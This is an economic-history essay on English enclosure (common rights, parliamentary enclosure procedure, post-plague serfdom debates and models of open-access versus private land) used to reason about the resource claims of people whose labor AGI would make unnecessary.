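# What enclosure history suggests about the resource claims of people whose labor is no longer needed

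## What rights did people hold in land, and how did enclosure end them?

Enclosure replaced shared or customary use of land with one owner's exclusive control. In England the process lasted from the twelfth century until just before the First World War. At its start many villagers could graze animals, cut fuel or gather wood on land that belonged to someone else, but few still could by its end.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI and robotics able to do nearly all economically valuable work. If AGI made most human labor unnecessary, wages would no longer give most households their share of what the economy produces. Their claims to resources would have to rest instead on property, law, votes or public payments. English villagers held several of these kinds of claims on land, the resource that mattered most to them, and much evidence survives about what happened to those claims.

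### The village before enclosure

The parish of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire kept the classic open-field layout into the 1790s. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) uses it as its example. Barton had three large open fields, and each farmer's land lay in strips scattered across them. Beyond the fields were meadows running down to the river, a marsh, pastures for cows and horses, and open upland grazing on the wolds. Most parishes were messier by the eighteenth century, because owners had been hedging off bits of land for generations. At Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire, one large farm was 72 percent hedged, with the rest still in the open fields or in claims on the commons.

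*Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) describes three sorts of common land. On the common arable, each strip was private while crops were growing on it. After harvest, and in fallow years, everyone with common rights could graze animals across the whole field. The common meadow worked the same way, with private plots for hay and then shared grazing. The waste was permanent rough pasture such as heath, fen or moor.

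All of this land had owners. The lord of the manor, which was both an estate and a unit of local government, normally owned the soil of the waste. A common right allowed a person to take something from land they did not own. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Land ownership, use and rights* lists five usual kinds: grazing livestock, cutting wood or bracken (estovers), digging turf or peat for fuel (turbary), taking sand, stone or coal from the soil, and fishing. Most of these rights were limited, often to what the person's household needed.

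The manor court ran the system. Its jury decided what was sown in each field and when the fields opened to animals, so even the largest farmer could not crop his strips as he liked. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) describes some juries whose members served in rotation and others that the lord's steward picked. The court also set stints, which were caps on the number of animals each person could graze. These fixed numbers gradually replaced an older rule that let commoners graze as many animals as their own holdings could feed through the winter. Shaw-Taylor gives typical stints: two cows and six to ten sheep for a cottage with common rights, and perhaps one cow for every 30 acres in the open fields.

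### One cow, six kinds of claim

The right to graze a cow on the common could be valuable to a poor household. *‘The Bull Is Half the Herd’* (Tan, 2002) reports that a cow could bring in up to half of a male laborer's yearly wage through milk, calves and manure. But a cow gives no milk until she has conceived, and a barren cow produced only six to eight shillings' worth of manure a year and cost £4 (80 shillings) in rent and feed. The household therefore needed a bull as well as grass, and very few owned one. In Myddle, Shropshire, inventories from 1664 to 1701 list two bulls and 73 cows. Village by-laws required certain landowners to put a bull on the common, so access to the common gave a cottager the use of a bull as well as pasture. In 1740 Robert Ekins was fined 13 shillings and fourpence for failing to provide one.

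Neighbors who each kept a cow on the same pasture might differ greatly in how secure their access to it was.

A freeholder owned strips of arable land outright. Grazing rights came with the strips and belonged to whoever owned or occupied them, an arrangement lawyers called common appendant. A copyholder held land by the custom of the manor, with an entry in the manor court's rolls as proof of title. Courts would enforce that custom, but it varied between manors. On many manors an heir could take over the holding by paying a fee, and a copyholder under a strong custom was nearly as secure as a freeholder.

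A leaseholder held the land, and with it the right to graze a cow on the common, until the lease ended. Some leases ran for the lives of three named people. Tenants at will also had grazing only while they held the land, and the landlord could end their tenancy at short notice.

Certain cottages carried common rights, typically to graze two cows. The right was attached to the building, so a laborer who rented such a cottage could keep cows for as long as the tenancy lasted, and the owner kept the right when the laborer moved out.

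The last group used the common because nobody stopped them. Squatters built huts on the waste, and in one part of the country a settler who put up a cottage overnight and had smoke coming from the chimney by morning could stay. Long use could become a right under the legal doctrine of prescription. But in Gateward's case of 1603 the judges held that "inhabitants" were too vague a body to hold a common right, so the people of Stixswold in Lincolnshire lost their customary grazing on the waste. However long a family had lived in a village, residence alone gave it no common right. Hammond and Hammond point out that after the ruling, the inhabitants at large needed a charter of incorporation to prove a claim.

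Historians disagree about how many families had only this last kind of access, or none. Hammond and Hammond doubted that the old village held many day laborers without land or common rights. Shaw-Taylor matched the owners and tenants of common-field land and common-right cottages to their occupations in a number of villages in the south-east Midlands, and concluded that 85 percent of agricultural laborers had no access to common land at the end of the eighteenth century. Shaw-Taylor's evidence is much better, but it comes from one region and a late date, and a search for rights attached to land and houses could miss cows that grazed on sufferance. There was probably little room for such cows, however. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, estimate that the waste open to the landless poor made up 4 percent of England's land in 1600, most of it of marginal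 value. On most other commons, stints excluded anyone without a formal property right.

### Three ways to enclose

The simplest route was to buy everyone out. If one person acquired all the land over which common rights ran, and all the holdings that carried those rights, nobody remained to exercise them and they lapsed. Lawyers called this unity of possession. It took money and patience, and Tennyson (2013), in *From Unanimity to Proportionality*, notes a legal hurdle as well: the buyer's titles to the various pieces had to be of an identical kind. It could also go wrong commercially. At Bolnhurst in Bedfordshire three speculators bought as much land as they could, planning to enclose it and sell at a profit. The land turned out to be worth much less than they had thought, and they were left letting it from year to year while improvements stood still. (A lord who wanted only the waste had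 another option. Under the Statute of Merton of 1235 he could enclose part of it, provided he left enough for his tenants.)

Owners could also agree to enclose together. Enclosing a whole parish this way required every landowner's consent, so it worked best where there were few of them. Agreements were hard to enforce at common law, because courts would only award damages against someone who backed out. The court of Chancery could order a reluctant party to hand over the land or leave the new hedges alone, and by the later sixteenth century enclosers were taking their agreements there. Where not everyone agreed, people enclosed piecemeal, exchanging strips with neighbors and hedging off what they could.

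Acts of Parliament gradually took away a single owner's power to block enclosure. According to a summary of Tennyson's earlier work in Legal History Blog's *Tennyson on Legal Precedents of the Parliamentary Enclosure Movement* (2010), Parliament first adopted Chancery's norm that everyone with a property interest must consent, then gradually relaxed it. For example, a 1737 Act for Ashenden lists the proprietors who had agreed and excepts, by name, James and Mary Hynd, who had a quarter share in a holding of no more than twenty acres. The enclosure went ahead without their agreement. By 1750, a bill could pass with the consent of the owners of 80 percent of the affected property.

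### How an Act worked

The process began in the parish, where the landowners who wanted enclosure negotiated among themselves, hired a lawyer to draft a bill and held a public meeting on it. They then had to post their petition on the church door on three summer Sundays before the next session of Parliament.

A consent document accompanied the petition. It listed every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether the owner supported the enclosure, opposed it or was neutral. Tenants and laborers who owned no land were not listed. Parliament weighed the owners' answers by the value of their land. *Parliamentary Enclosures* (Turner, 1986) quotes the Hammonds' line that "the suffrages were not counted but weighed". Suppose the land of a parish was worth £1,000 a year, and one man owned £700 of it, two others £50 each, and forty smallholders the remaining £200 between them.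 If the three largest owners consented and all forty smallholders refused, 80 percent of the value would still be in favor.

For most of the period, no official threshold set how much support an enclosure bill needed. Heldring and colleagues give the usual figure as three-quarters or four-fifths by value and mention bills that passed with less, while Berkshire Enclosure, a guide to the procedure, says that a simple majority by value was legally enough. The *Inclosure Act 1836* introduced the first general rule requiring two-thirds of the interested parties in number as well as in value. By then most of the enclosing was over, and the count still included only people with a recognized interest in the land.

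In Parliament, a committee of members checked the bill against the standing orders, a long list of procedural requirements. Both Houses usually followed the committee's recommendation. Opponents could petition against a bill.

Once the bill became law, the commissioners it named, usually three, took charge. A surveyor, also named in the bill, mapped the land. The commissioners then held meetings where people presented their claims and tried to prove them. This could be slow, because many uses of the common were informal and the commissioners had to ask local residents who took what from where. Anyone unhappy with a decision could appeal to the county magistrates at Quarter Sessions or to Chancery.

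At the end, the commissioners issued the award, a document and map dividing the land. They put it on the church door and had it read publicly. At Kingston Deverill, a little over three years passed between the commissioners' first meeting in June 1782 and the award in August 1785. Berkshire Enclosure gives a range of one to ten years for the process, counting from the first talks among the landowners.

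The award extinguished common rights over the land it covered. It replaced scattered strips with compact blocks and gave new plots to those whose claims the commissioners accepted, but some kinds of use brought no compensation. At Barton all the common land disappeared. New roads crossed the parish, and the owners of the tithes (a tenth of the produce, originally due to the church) gave them up in exchange for land. After enclosure, three families owned 63 percent of the parish.

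The landowners then had to pay for the lawyers, surveyor, commissioners and roads in proportion to their holdings, and each had to fence or hedge the new plots. Historians once put the total cost at £2 to £3 an acre, but Turner found that with fencing it could reach £12. Heldring and colleagues, drawing on another of Turner's works, treat £12 as a lower bound for the average. By their figures, a farmer with 20 acres faced a bill of £240 at enclosure, nearly five years' income from the farm. Even at £3 an acre, the same farmer would have owed £60, more than a year's income, so a smallholder with a legal right to land might still be unable to afford to keep it.

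### How much land, and when

Parliament passed its first enclosure Act in 1604, for Radipole in Dorset, and its last in 1914. UK Parliament's *Key dates* counts 5,265 Acts in all, and nearly three-quarters of them (3,828) date from 1750 to 1819. Together they covered about 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England, according to UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land*.

So Parliament dealt with the last part of a much longer process. The best-known chronology is by the historian J. R. Wordie, whose figures Turner sets out:

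| Period | Share of England's land |
|---|---|
| Already enclosed in 1500 | 45% |
| Enclosed 1500–1599 | 2% |
| Enclosed 1600–1699 | 24% |
| Enclosed 1700–1799 | 13% |
| Enclosed 1800–1914 | 11.4% |
| Still common in 1914 | 4.6% |

On this count, owners had enclosed about 71 percent of England by 1700. The first row needs some care, since it includes land that had never been in open fields. The seventeenth-century figure is even less certain. Wordie estimated enclosure for the other periods and assigned the remaining land, about a quarter of the country, to the century with the thinnest records. Turner doubts that so much enclosure could have happened with so little contemporary comment, and suspects that it was spread over several centuries. Clark and Clark, using a sample of land owned by charities, estimate that common land was already down to a third of the total in 1500 and 27 percent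 in 1600. Their account and Wordie's differ by centuries on when the early enclosing took place, but agree fairly well that between 70 and 75 percent of the land was enclosed by 1750.

Parliamentary enclosure, the last phase, was more abrupt in some counties than national shares suggest. In Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Cambridgeshire it took in more than half of all the land in less than a century. It hardly touched the south-east, the south-west or the Welsh borders, where little open field was left to enclose. It came mostly in two bursts of about twenty years each, one in the 1760s and 1770s and the other during the wars with France that began in 1793.

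Private agreements continued after Acts became common. Later work on local records, cited by Heldring and colleagues, found agreements as frequent as Acts in four southern counties, although Turner thought Acts far exceeded agreements after 1750. About 3 percent of England is still common land, according to the Foundation for Common Land's *Origins of Common Land*. At Laxton in Nottinghamshire, tenants still farm strips in open fields and report to the jury of a manor court.

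## Did landholders enclose because they needed less labor?

English landowners enclosed mainly to raise their rents, and farming with fewer people was only one way of doing that. *A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2024) quotes the economic historian Robert Allen, who wrote that landowners "invariably" started enclosures because they expected their tenants to pay more afterwards. Putting sheep on land that a whole village had plowed could raise the rent, but so could plowing up a heath and hiring laborers to grow wheat there. For a long period after the Black Death, landholders had too few workers and tried to stop them from leaving.

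### Scarce labor after the Black Death

In 1300 England was crowded, and many villagers were serfs, or villeins. They held land from a lord, needed permission to leave the manor, and owed work and payments that the lord could increase. *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (Brenner, 1976) cites an estimate that lords took about half of what an unfree peasant produced.

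The plague reached England in 1348 and killed perhaps a third to a half of the population. Holdings stood empty, and the surviving workers could ask for better terms. Lords tried to keep the people they still had. Before the plague they had let villeins leave fairly readily, because replacements were easy to find. Now they charged much more for permission to leave, demanded more guarantors for anyone who left, limited the years a villein could spend away, and forced some villeins to take over vacant holdings. Parliament passed laws to hold down wages, and in some places rents actually rose.

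By 1400 this campaign had clearly failed. Villeins ran away to manors with better terms, refused payments and sometimes rebelled, and by the middle of the fifteenth century serfdom in England was largely over. Customary tenants did best in this period, when their labor was scarcest. Many of the old villein holdings became copyholds, with rents that custom fixed and inflation later eroded.

But landlords kept two advantages that became important later. They could often add the vacant holdings to their demesne, the land under their own control, and then let that land on leases instead of customary terms. Many also kept the right to charge an entry fine, a fee due whenever a holding passed to an heir or a buyer. Where custom did not limit the fine, a lord could set it so high that the heir had to give up the land. Lords had little reason to do this while tenants were hard to find, but once the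 population recovered, it became a way to remove them.

### Why scarcity freed some peasants and enserfed others

Lords in eastern Europe also faced a shortage of people, but there the peasants ended up worse off. Peasants in Brandenburg, Pomerania, East Prussia and Poland had been among the freest in Europe. Population fell from the late fourteenth century, and over the next two centuries or so lords took away the peasants' right to move and much of their land. Russian peasants were free before 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later.

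*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) explains why a shortage of labor might lead to bondage. Suppose that good land is free and that a family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on it. A landowner who wants to hire this family must offer at least 100 bushels, which leaves nothing for rent. Giving landowners legal title to all the land does not help them much while land is still plentiful, because they compete for workers and bid the pay back up toward 100 bushels. But if the government forbids the family to move, the bidding stops, and the landowner can leave the family 50 bushels to live on and keep the other 50.

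Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, and therefore few great landlords. The Russian government wanted a large class of landowners because it gave soldiers land in return for their service. But peasants were moving to the Volga region, which Russia began to conquer in 1552, so the government restricted their movement. Nineteenth-century Russian novelists still described a landowner's wealth by the number of "souls", or male serfs, he owned.

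The same model explains why landowners might stop needing serfs. As population grows and free land runs out, an extra family adds less to the harvest. If it adds only 50 bushels, it will have to accept work for about 50, and the landowner collects rent without having to hold anyone by force. Domar puts the owner's choice as an inequality. It pays to free a bound worker only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

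where P is what a free worker (f) or a bound worker (s) produces, and W is what each costs. Say a free worker produces 20 bushels more but costs 50 more. The owner will keep the serf. If population growth brings the difference in cost down to 10 bushels, free labor becomes the better bargain. Workers in this situation "become free provided they stay poor", in Domar's words, and land becomes the thing worth owning.

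Domar admitted that the model could not account for England after 1348. A labor shortage makes lords want to bind peasants but also gives peasants more bargaining power, and the model takes the government's decision as given. He suggested that English landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most tenants would have welcomed other people's tenants. He also wondered whether lords had avoided the shortage by switching to sheep, which need few workers. Export figures did not support this idea, since legal exports of English wool, raw and as cloth, fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400 and by another 12 percent by 1450.

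Brenner's target was a group of historians who explained changes in rents and freedom by the rise and fall of population, but his objection also applies to any simple reading of Domar. Similar changes in population had opposite results in different places:

| | Where landlords prevailed | Where peasants prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor scarce, after 1350 | East of the Elbe, lords imposed serfdom | In England and Catalonia, serfdom ended |
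| Labor plentiful, after 1500 | In England, landlords merged holdings into large leased farms | In much of France, peasants kept heritable land at fixed dues |

Brenner argues that the power of each class decided the outcome. In Catalonia, the landlords' assembly repeatedly passed laws restricting peasants' movement, and the peasants raised armies. The settlement that ended the war in 1486 gave them personal freedom and permanent possession of their land at fixed dues. It also let them keep the vacant holdings they had occupied since the plague, the kind of land that English peasants often lost.

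This kind of argument is circular if the only evidence that peasants were strong is that they won, but Brenner offers some independent evidence. In western Germany, villagers had spent generations managing commons together and defending them against lords. Many villages had written charters, and many elected their own magistrates. Settlers in the east had generally arrived under a lord's direction. In most places they had no common land. They usually had a single lord, and their village head answered to him or had inherited the post. East Prussia was the only part of eastern Germany to rebel in 1525, and the revolt centered on a district where old and unusually strong village communities had survived. The revolt failed, so village organization was not enough on its own.

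Brenner explains the French case by the crown's interests. French kings taxed peasants directly, which gave them a reason to stop landlords from taking the peasants' land or charging them high rents. The English crown depended much more on landlords. English peasants also fought for secure tenure, and high entry fines were a major grievance in Kett's Rebellion of 1549. They failed to win it, and by the end of the seventeenth century landlords controlled perhaps 70 to 75 percent of the cultivable land.

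Later evidence partly supports Domar. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757, all within one political system. Where there was more land per worker, lords coerced their serfs more, although the effect weakened as the ratio rose. This supports Domar's account of what lords wanted when labor was scarce, but scarcity did not determine whether they got it. The study cannot show why Bohemia had serfdom to begin with, and Brenner's comparisons are more persuasive on that question.

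### Sheep and the laws against depopulation

Converting plowland to sheep pasture was the clearest case of English landholders needing fewer people. One shepherd could look after land that had given work to many plowmen and harvesters. *The Tragedy of Private Property* (Fairlie 2009) dates this kind of enclosure from the fourteenth to the seventeenth century and reports that several hundred villages disappeared, though the plague had already shrunk many of them. John Rous, a Warwickshire priest, wrote the first known complaint about it between about 1459 and 1486. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) made the subject famous by describing sheep that devour people.

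The occupants' legal claim mattered. According to a historian whom Heldring and colleagues quote, landowners in the north-east lowlands could clear whole townships because most residents were only tenants at will.

Population was growing again in the sixteenth century, and wages were falling behind prices. Low wages alone would have encouraged landholders to hire more workers, but they turned to sheep because they expected grazing to pay better than grain even when labor was cheap. The usual explanation is the demand for wool. Bradley (1918) doubted this and argued that centuries of cropping had worn out the soil. Either way, the new use of the land did not require the labor of most villagers.

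The government tried to stop enclosure. In an Act of 1489, Parliament complained that in places where two hundred people had once earned a living, only two or three herdsmen now had work, and that the loss of people weakened the country's defenses. It ordered owners to keep up any farmhouse let with twenty acres or more of plowland. In 1517 Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, sent out commissioners to find out who had destroyed houses and converted land. An Act of the 1530s limited most sheep farmers to 2,400 animals. Charles I set up further commissions against enclosure in the seventeenth century, although he also enclosed land.

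Fairlie thinks these measures limited enclosure. They may have helped, since both Wordie's figures and Clark and Clark's show little enclosure in the sixteenth century. But many landlords sat in Parliament or served as local magistrates, so the people who had to enforce the laws often had an interest in breaking them. The crown also wanted soldiers, taxpayers and a quiet countryside, which it could get without guaranteeing anyone a right to land. By the eighteenth century Parliament was passing Acts to carry out enclosures.

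### Did parliamentary enclosure need more workers or fewer?

Karl Marx thought that the Acts helped to create the industrial working class. In a passage that Heldring and colleagues quote, he wrote that the theft of communal property had assisted in "'setting free' the agricultural population as a proletariat for the needs of industry". On this account, people who lost their independent living to enclosure went to work in the factories.

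The first half of the claim conflicts with Shaw-Taylor's evidence, also set out in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002), that most Midland laborers had no common rights to lose. These laborers already depended on wages, so the Acts could end their informal uses of the common but could not have made them wage laborers.

Chambers (1953), in *Enclosure and Labour Supply in the Industrial Revolution*, argued that enclosed farming often needed more labor than before. Workers had to plant hedges, dig ditches and build roads, and once the fields were in use, crops such as turnips needed hoeing on land that would previously have lain fallow. Chambers attributed the growing supply of wage laborers mainly to population growth. Snell (1985), in *Annals of the Labouring Poor*, quotes his view that the sources of this growth "were not the direct or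 indirect product of compulsion", and notes that later historians repeated his argument in stronger terms.

But population was rising almost everywhere, so a village that grew after enclosure might have grown faster without it. In 1978, the economic historian N. F. R. Crafts compared counties and found a small association between parliamentary enclosure and people moving away.

Allen's work suggests that in some districts enclosure cut the number of jobs. In *Revolución en los campos* (2004), a collection of his essays in Spanish, he argues that small farmers had made most of the improvements in crop yields before 1750, many of them in open fields. Enclosure and large farms raised productivity only by employing fewer people. This could still be very profitable for a landowner. If a farmer can grow the same crops after enclosure with £40 of wages instead of £60, the landlord can raise the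 rent by up to £20 and leave the farmer no worse off. Allen (1992), in *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, a study of the south Midlands, concludes that enclosures and large farms enriched landowners without benefiting workers, farmers or consumers. (Heldring and colleagues disagree about yields, and find large gains.)

Geography explains much of the disagreement with Chambers. Farmers needed fewer workers where enclosure turned heavy Midland plowland into permanent grass. In the east, enclosure increased both the area under grain and employment, according to evidence cited in *England's Two Agricultural Revolutions* (Boyer 1993), a review of Allen's book. The choice of farms studied also matters. Allen (1982) compared open and enclosed farms using figures that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had collected on his tours, but warned that they included too few purely grassland farms to analyze.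 The study therefore provides little evidence about the conversions likely to save the most labor.

In theory, enclosure can either reduce or increase the demand for labor. In Baker and Conning's model, people who farm open land share everything it produces, while an owner of enclosed land hires workers only as long as each extra one adds more than the wage. Enclosure therefore pushes people off the land and lowers wages if farming methods stay the same, but if it makes the land productive enough, owners may want to hire more people than worked there before. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports the claim that enclosed land employed more people in the eighteenth century, but adds that there were fewer cottages, which made it harder for laborers to marry and settle.

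Heldring and colleagues compared people's parish of birth with where they lived in the 1851 census to count those who had moved to Lancashire, Cheshire or the West Riding of Yorkshire, the main industrial counties. Parishes enclosed by Act were 3 percentage points more likely to be in the group that sent the highest share of their migrants there. This is a large difference, since only about 5 percent of all parishes were in that group. But migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing. Most people moved short distances, and many enclosed parishes were close to the industrial north. So Marx was partly right that people left enclosed villages, but there is little sign that enclosure led them to factory work.

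### Enclosure to make laborers dependent

Some supporters of enclosure wanted laborers to turn up for work more often. A family with a cow, some geese and free fuel could turn down a day's wages when it preferred to do something else, which inconvenienced farmers at harvest.

In a 1794 report on Shropshire for the Board of Agriculture, a body that promoted better farming, J. Bishton wrote that the use of common land "operates upon the mind as a sort of independence" (quoted in Hammond and Hammond). He expected that once the commons were gone, laborers would work every day of the year and send their children out to work early. The lower ranks would also become more obedient, which he thought the times required. In his report on Somerset from the same decade, John Billingsley complained that a cottager who spent his days wandering after his cattle lost the habit of regular work.

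Hammond and Hammond were hostile to enclosure and picked out the most revealing passages, and nobody can tell how many landowners signed a consent document for this reason, since higher rent was motive enough. But Bishton and Billingsley were writing for landowners and farmers, and presumably chose arguments they expected these readers to like. Their reasoning also fits Domar's model, in which employers who want cheap labor from free people need those people to have no land of their own to fall back on. A common was the nearest thing to free land that most English villages still had.

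Enclosure could therefore reduce landholders' need for labor or help them secure it. Tudor sheep farming needed fewer workers, as did the later enclosures that turned Midland plowland into grass. Eastern European serfdom secured labor by law, as English lords had tried and failed to do after 1348. Where parliamentary enclosure brought more land under grain, it secured labor by leaving people with fewer ways to live without wages. These laborers lost access to land but kept some bargaining power, however little, because employers still wanted their work. The people displaced by sheep had much less. Their position, and that of the tenants whom landlords later removed in the Highland clearances, is closer to that of workers after AGI.

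## Why does losing land cost people more when their labor is worth less?

People who work shared land earn income from both their labor and the land itself. The income from the land, here called rent, comes to them through their access to it. Both incomes come from the same harvest, so nobody has to tell them apart. Enclosure without compensation takes the rent and leaves people with whatever an employer will pay for their labor. Where employers need few workers, as on a sheep farm, people lose most of both incomes at once.

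### Average and marginal product

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the basic result in 1974. On land that anyone may use, the people who are there share what it produces, so each gets the average product: total output divided by the number of workers. Owners stop hiring when an extra worker would add less than the wage, so the wage settles at the marginal product, which is what the last worker adds. On a fixed area of land each new worker adds less than the one before, and the marginal product is therefore below the average. Baker and Conning write the difference as

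average product = marginal product + (rent per acre × acres per worker)

Cohen and Weitzman (1975), who built a model of English enclosure on this result, give an example with two villages and five workers. Village A has better land, but output per worker falls faster there as more people work it. With x people working in a village, each produces 12 − 2x in A and 7 − x/2 in B. While the land is open, people move until they would get the same in either village. This happens with three people in A and two in B, when everyone gets 6 and total output is 30. This wastes labor, because a little more work in A would add nothing to the harvest, while in B it would add 5 per worker. Private owners would employ two people in A and three in B, and output would rise to 32.5. But the wage would be 4, so the workers would get 20 between them instead of 30, and the owners would get 12.5.

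Cohen and Weitzman prove that workers lose in every case of this kind. If at least one village has as many workers after enclosure as before, its average product cannot have risen, and the wage is now the marginal product, which is lower than the average product. If every village has fewer workers, the land produces less than it used to, and everyone's wages have to come out of that smaller total. Either way, the wage is below the old average product.

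Weitzman concluded that labor "will always be better off with (inefficient) free access rights". Baker and Conning point out that the "always" holds only if anyone can use the land before enclosure, enclosure costs nothing and covers all of the land, the owners pay no compensation, and farming methods stay the same.

The effect on any particular piece of land is less certain. Open access crowds land of average or better quality, but *Free access vs private ownership* (de Meza and Gould, 1985) shows that poor land may have more or fewer workers than a private owner would employ. In Cohen and Weitzman's model, some land that nobody farmed while better land was open comes into use after enclosure, because people will now work for less. New plowland on a heath could therefore be a sign that wages had fallen.

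In their model, the owner switches to sheep to save on wages, and would do so even if no new technique had appeared. Villagers might think instead that the new kind of farming had made them unnecessary. The owner could let all the villagers stay if they all agreed to pay the full market rent, but they would refuse, because paying it would leave them worse off than people in villages that were still open.

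### When enclosure is profitable but not worthwhile

Baker and Conning relax most of Weitzman's conditions. In their model, land T and labor L produce T^(1−α) × L^α on the commons, where α is labor's share: the fraction of output that workers receive when their wage is their marginal product. Four other quantities matter:

- The productivity gain, θ, multiplies output on enclosed land. It can be less than 1, for example if fences get in the way.
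- The cost of enclosure, c, covers such things as fencing, lawyers and keeping people out.
- Governance of the commons, μ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, anyone can come in, and people who leave lose their share of the rent. At 1, newcomers pay the full value of a share, and people who leave can keep or sell theirs.
- Compensation, τ, is the fraction of the lost rent that the encloser has to pay to the former users. It also runs from 0 to 1.

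With one unit of land, one unit of people, and a labor share of one half, output on the commons is 1, of which 0.5 is rent. Enclosure raises output to 1.5, so θ is 1.5. If enclosure covers all the land, the wage and the new rent are each 0.75. Output is up by half, but people without compensation are a quarter poorer. On these assumptions, wages alone make up for the loss of open land only if output rises by more than a factor of 1/α, which is 2 here.

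Suppose a single owner is deciding whether to enclose all the land and doesn't have to compensate anyone. Enclosure adds 0.5 to output but gives the owner 0.75 in rent, so it is profitable if it costs less than 0.75. If it costs 0.6, the owner gains 0.15 even though total income, net of that cost, falls by 0.1. This is possible because part of the new rent is income that other people used to have. Even an enclosure that cut output to 0.9 would be profitable if it cost less than 0.45.

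If the owner must compensate the workers for the full old rent of 0.5, enclosure is profitable only if it costs less than 0.25. This stops the wasteful enclosures in this example, but it also stops some useful ones. An enclosure that cost 0.4 would add 0.5 to output, but it would not happen because the owner ignores the part of the gain that would go to the workers, who would have 1.25 in wages and compensation instead of 1.

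When many people can enclose land separately, a race can develop. The first person to fence a plot has to pay workers a wage of 1, because they can still earn that on the commons. At this wage the encloser employs 44 percent fewer people than the plot used to support, even though the land has become more productive, and earns a rent of 0.56. The people who leave crowd onto the remaining commons or look for wage work, which lowers wages and makes the next enclosure more profitable. By the time all the land is enclosed, the rent is 0.75. If enclosure costs 0.6, a lone encloser would lose money, but everyone able to enclose would gain if all the others did too. A small change in what people expect can then set off the enclosure of all the land.

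Where enclosure more than doubles output, it raises wages instead of lowering them, because each enclosed plot draws workers in. This benefit goes to people other than the encloser, so too little land may be enclosed. A single company with rights to all the land might deliberately leave some of it unenclosed to keep wages low. Edward Wakefield, whose ideas shaped British colonial policy in the nineteenth century, similarly wanted governments to charge enough for colonial land to delay settlers who wanted farms of their own, so that employers would have a reliable supply of workers.

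Private decisions about enclosure maximize total output only when governance and compensation are both complete. Improving one without the other can make matters worse. For example, good rules for the commons let people take outside work without giving up their share, so employers can pay lower wages. This raises rents on enclosed land, which makes the commons more profitable to enclose if compensation is not required. Secure shares can still benefit the people who hold them. Mexico's reforms of the 1990s let households on communal farms obtain certificates of ownership, so they could stop using the land without losing it. Baker and Conning cite a study that found households with certificates became 28 percent more likely to have a member who had migrated.

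### When the new use needs few workers

Baker and Conning assume that labor's share of output on enclosed land is fixed, so better methods raise output without changing how it is split between wages and rent. This simplification lets them show that enclosure can displace people even when the new methods have no particular bias against labor. Representing something like a sheep farm would require extending the model so that the new use also cuts labor's share.

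Suppose output still rises to 1.5, but labor's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The total is the same and the wage is a fifth of what it would otherwise have been:

| Income per person (1 before enclosure) | Labor's share stays at 0.5 | Labor's share falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage only | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Wage plus the old rent (0.5) | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Wage plus an equal share of the new rent | 1.5 | 1.5 |

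Compensation at the old rent leaves people better off than before in the first case and much worse off in the second. In both cases, the owner pays them 0.5, which matches the rent they lost. But in the second case, the market value of their work also falls, from 0.5 on the commons to 0.15, and the compensation does not cover that loss. The owner collects 1.35 in rent and keeps 0.85 after paying compensation.

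A share in the new rent works differently because it grows when income moves from wages to land. If people own all the land equally and also do the work, the split makes no difference to them, and they have 1.5 in both cases. (They would also have to pay for the enclosure, since no separate owner would have a reason to.)

A smaller share of the rent gives people less protection. If labor's share stays at 0.5, people need a third of the new rent to be as well off as they were on the commons. If labor's share falls to 0.1, they need 63 percent. People who had settled for a third would then have an income of 0.6, slightly less than the 0.65 they would have had with compensation at the old value. A share of the rent that looks generous while wages are good may therefore turn out to be too small.

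Owners would have good reason to choose the labor-saving use, which brings in a rent of 1.35 instead of 0.75 for the same output. An owner of all the land would prefer a labor-saving use even if it produced only 0.9 in total, less than the commons did, because the rent would be 90 percent of that, or 0.81, which is still more than 0.75.

### Work outside farming

The example so far has assumed that people have nowhere else to work. Suppose now that factories in a nearby town will hire anyone at a wage of 0.6. If labor's share of farm output stays at 0.5, nobody leaves, because farm work pays 0.75. If the share falls to 0.1, people leave until farm wages rise to 0.6, when only about a fifth of them remain on the land. Everyone then earns 0.6 instead of the 0.15 they would earn without the factories. Compensation at the old rent brings their income to 1.1, more than they had on the commons.

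Whether payment at the old value is enough therefore depends on work unrelated to the land. In this example, it is enough if people can earn at least 0.5 somewhere, which is what their work was worth on the commons. If they can earn only 0.15, they end up with 0.65. Landowners do better without the town, because its factories compete for their workers. Their rent before compensation is about 1.35 without the factories and 1.16 with them.

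Assuming a fixed factory wage is too optimistic if many people leave the land at the same time. Baker and Conning add a manufacturing sector with limited capital to their model, so the wage it offers falls as more workers arrive. People arriving from a whole region could lower that wage, even if those from one enclosed village might hardly affect it.

Landowners' spending can also create jobs. Cohen and Weitzman allow for owners who spend their rents on buildings, services and locally made goods. In their two-village example, if owners spent all of their rent on hiring people for such work, the wage would be about 5.2 instead of 4. Workers had 6 on open land, so they would lose about 0.8 instead of 2. If the owners spent their rents on foreign goods, the wage would stay at 4. AGI would by definition be able to do nearly all of the factory work and the services, so neither would reliably hold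 wages up.

The model probably understates how bad things could get when there is no other work. It assumes the wage falls until everyone has a job, even if nobody could live on the pay. At a wage of 0.15, some people might be too hungry to work, or might cost more to supervise than they produced.

### Regulated commons and people without a share

Few real commons were open to everyone. In *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) describe many cases in which users kept outsiders away and agreed on rules for using a resource sustainably. English manor courts did this with by-laws and stints, which limited how many animals each commoner could graze. Where such rules worked well, there was little overcrowding, so the case for enclosure had to rest on better farming methods.

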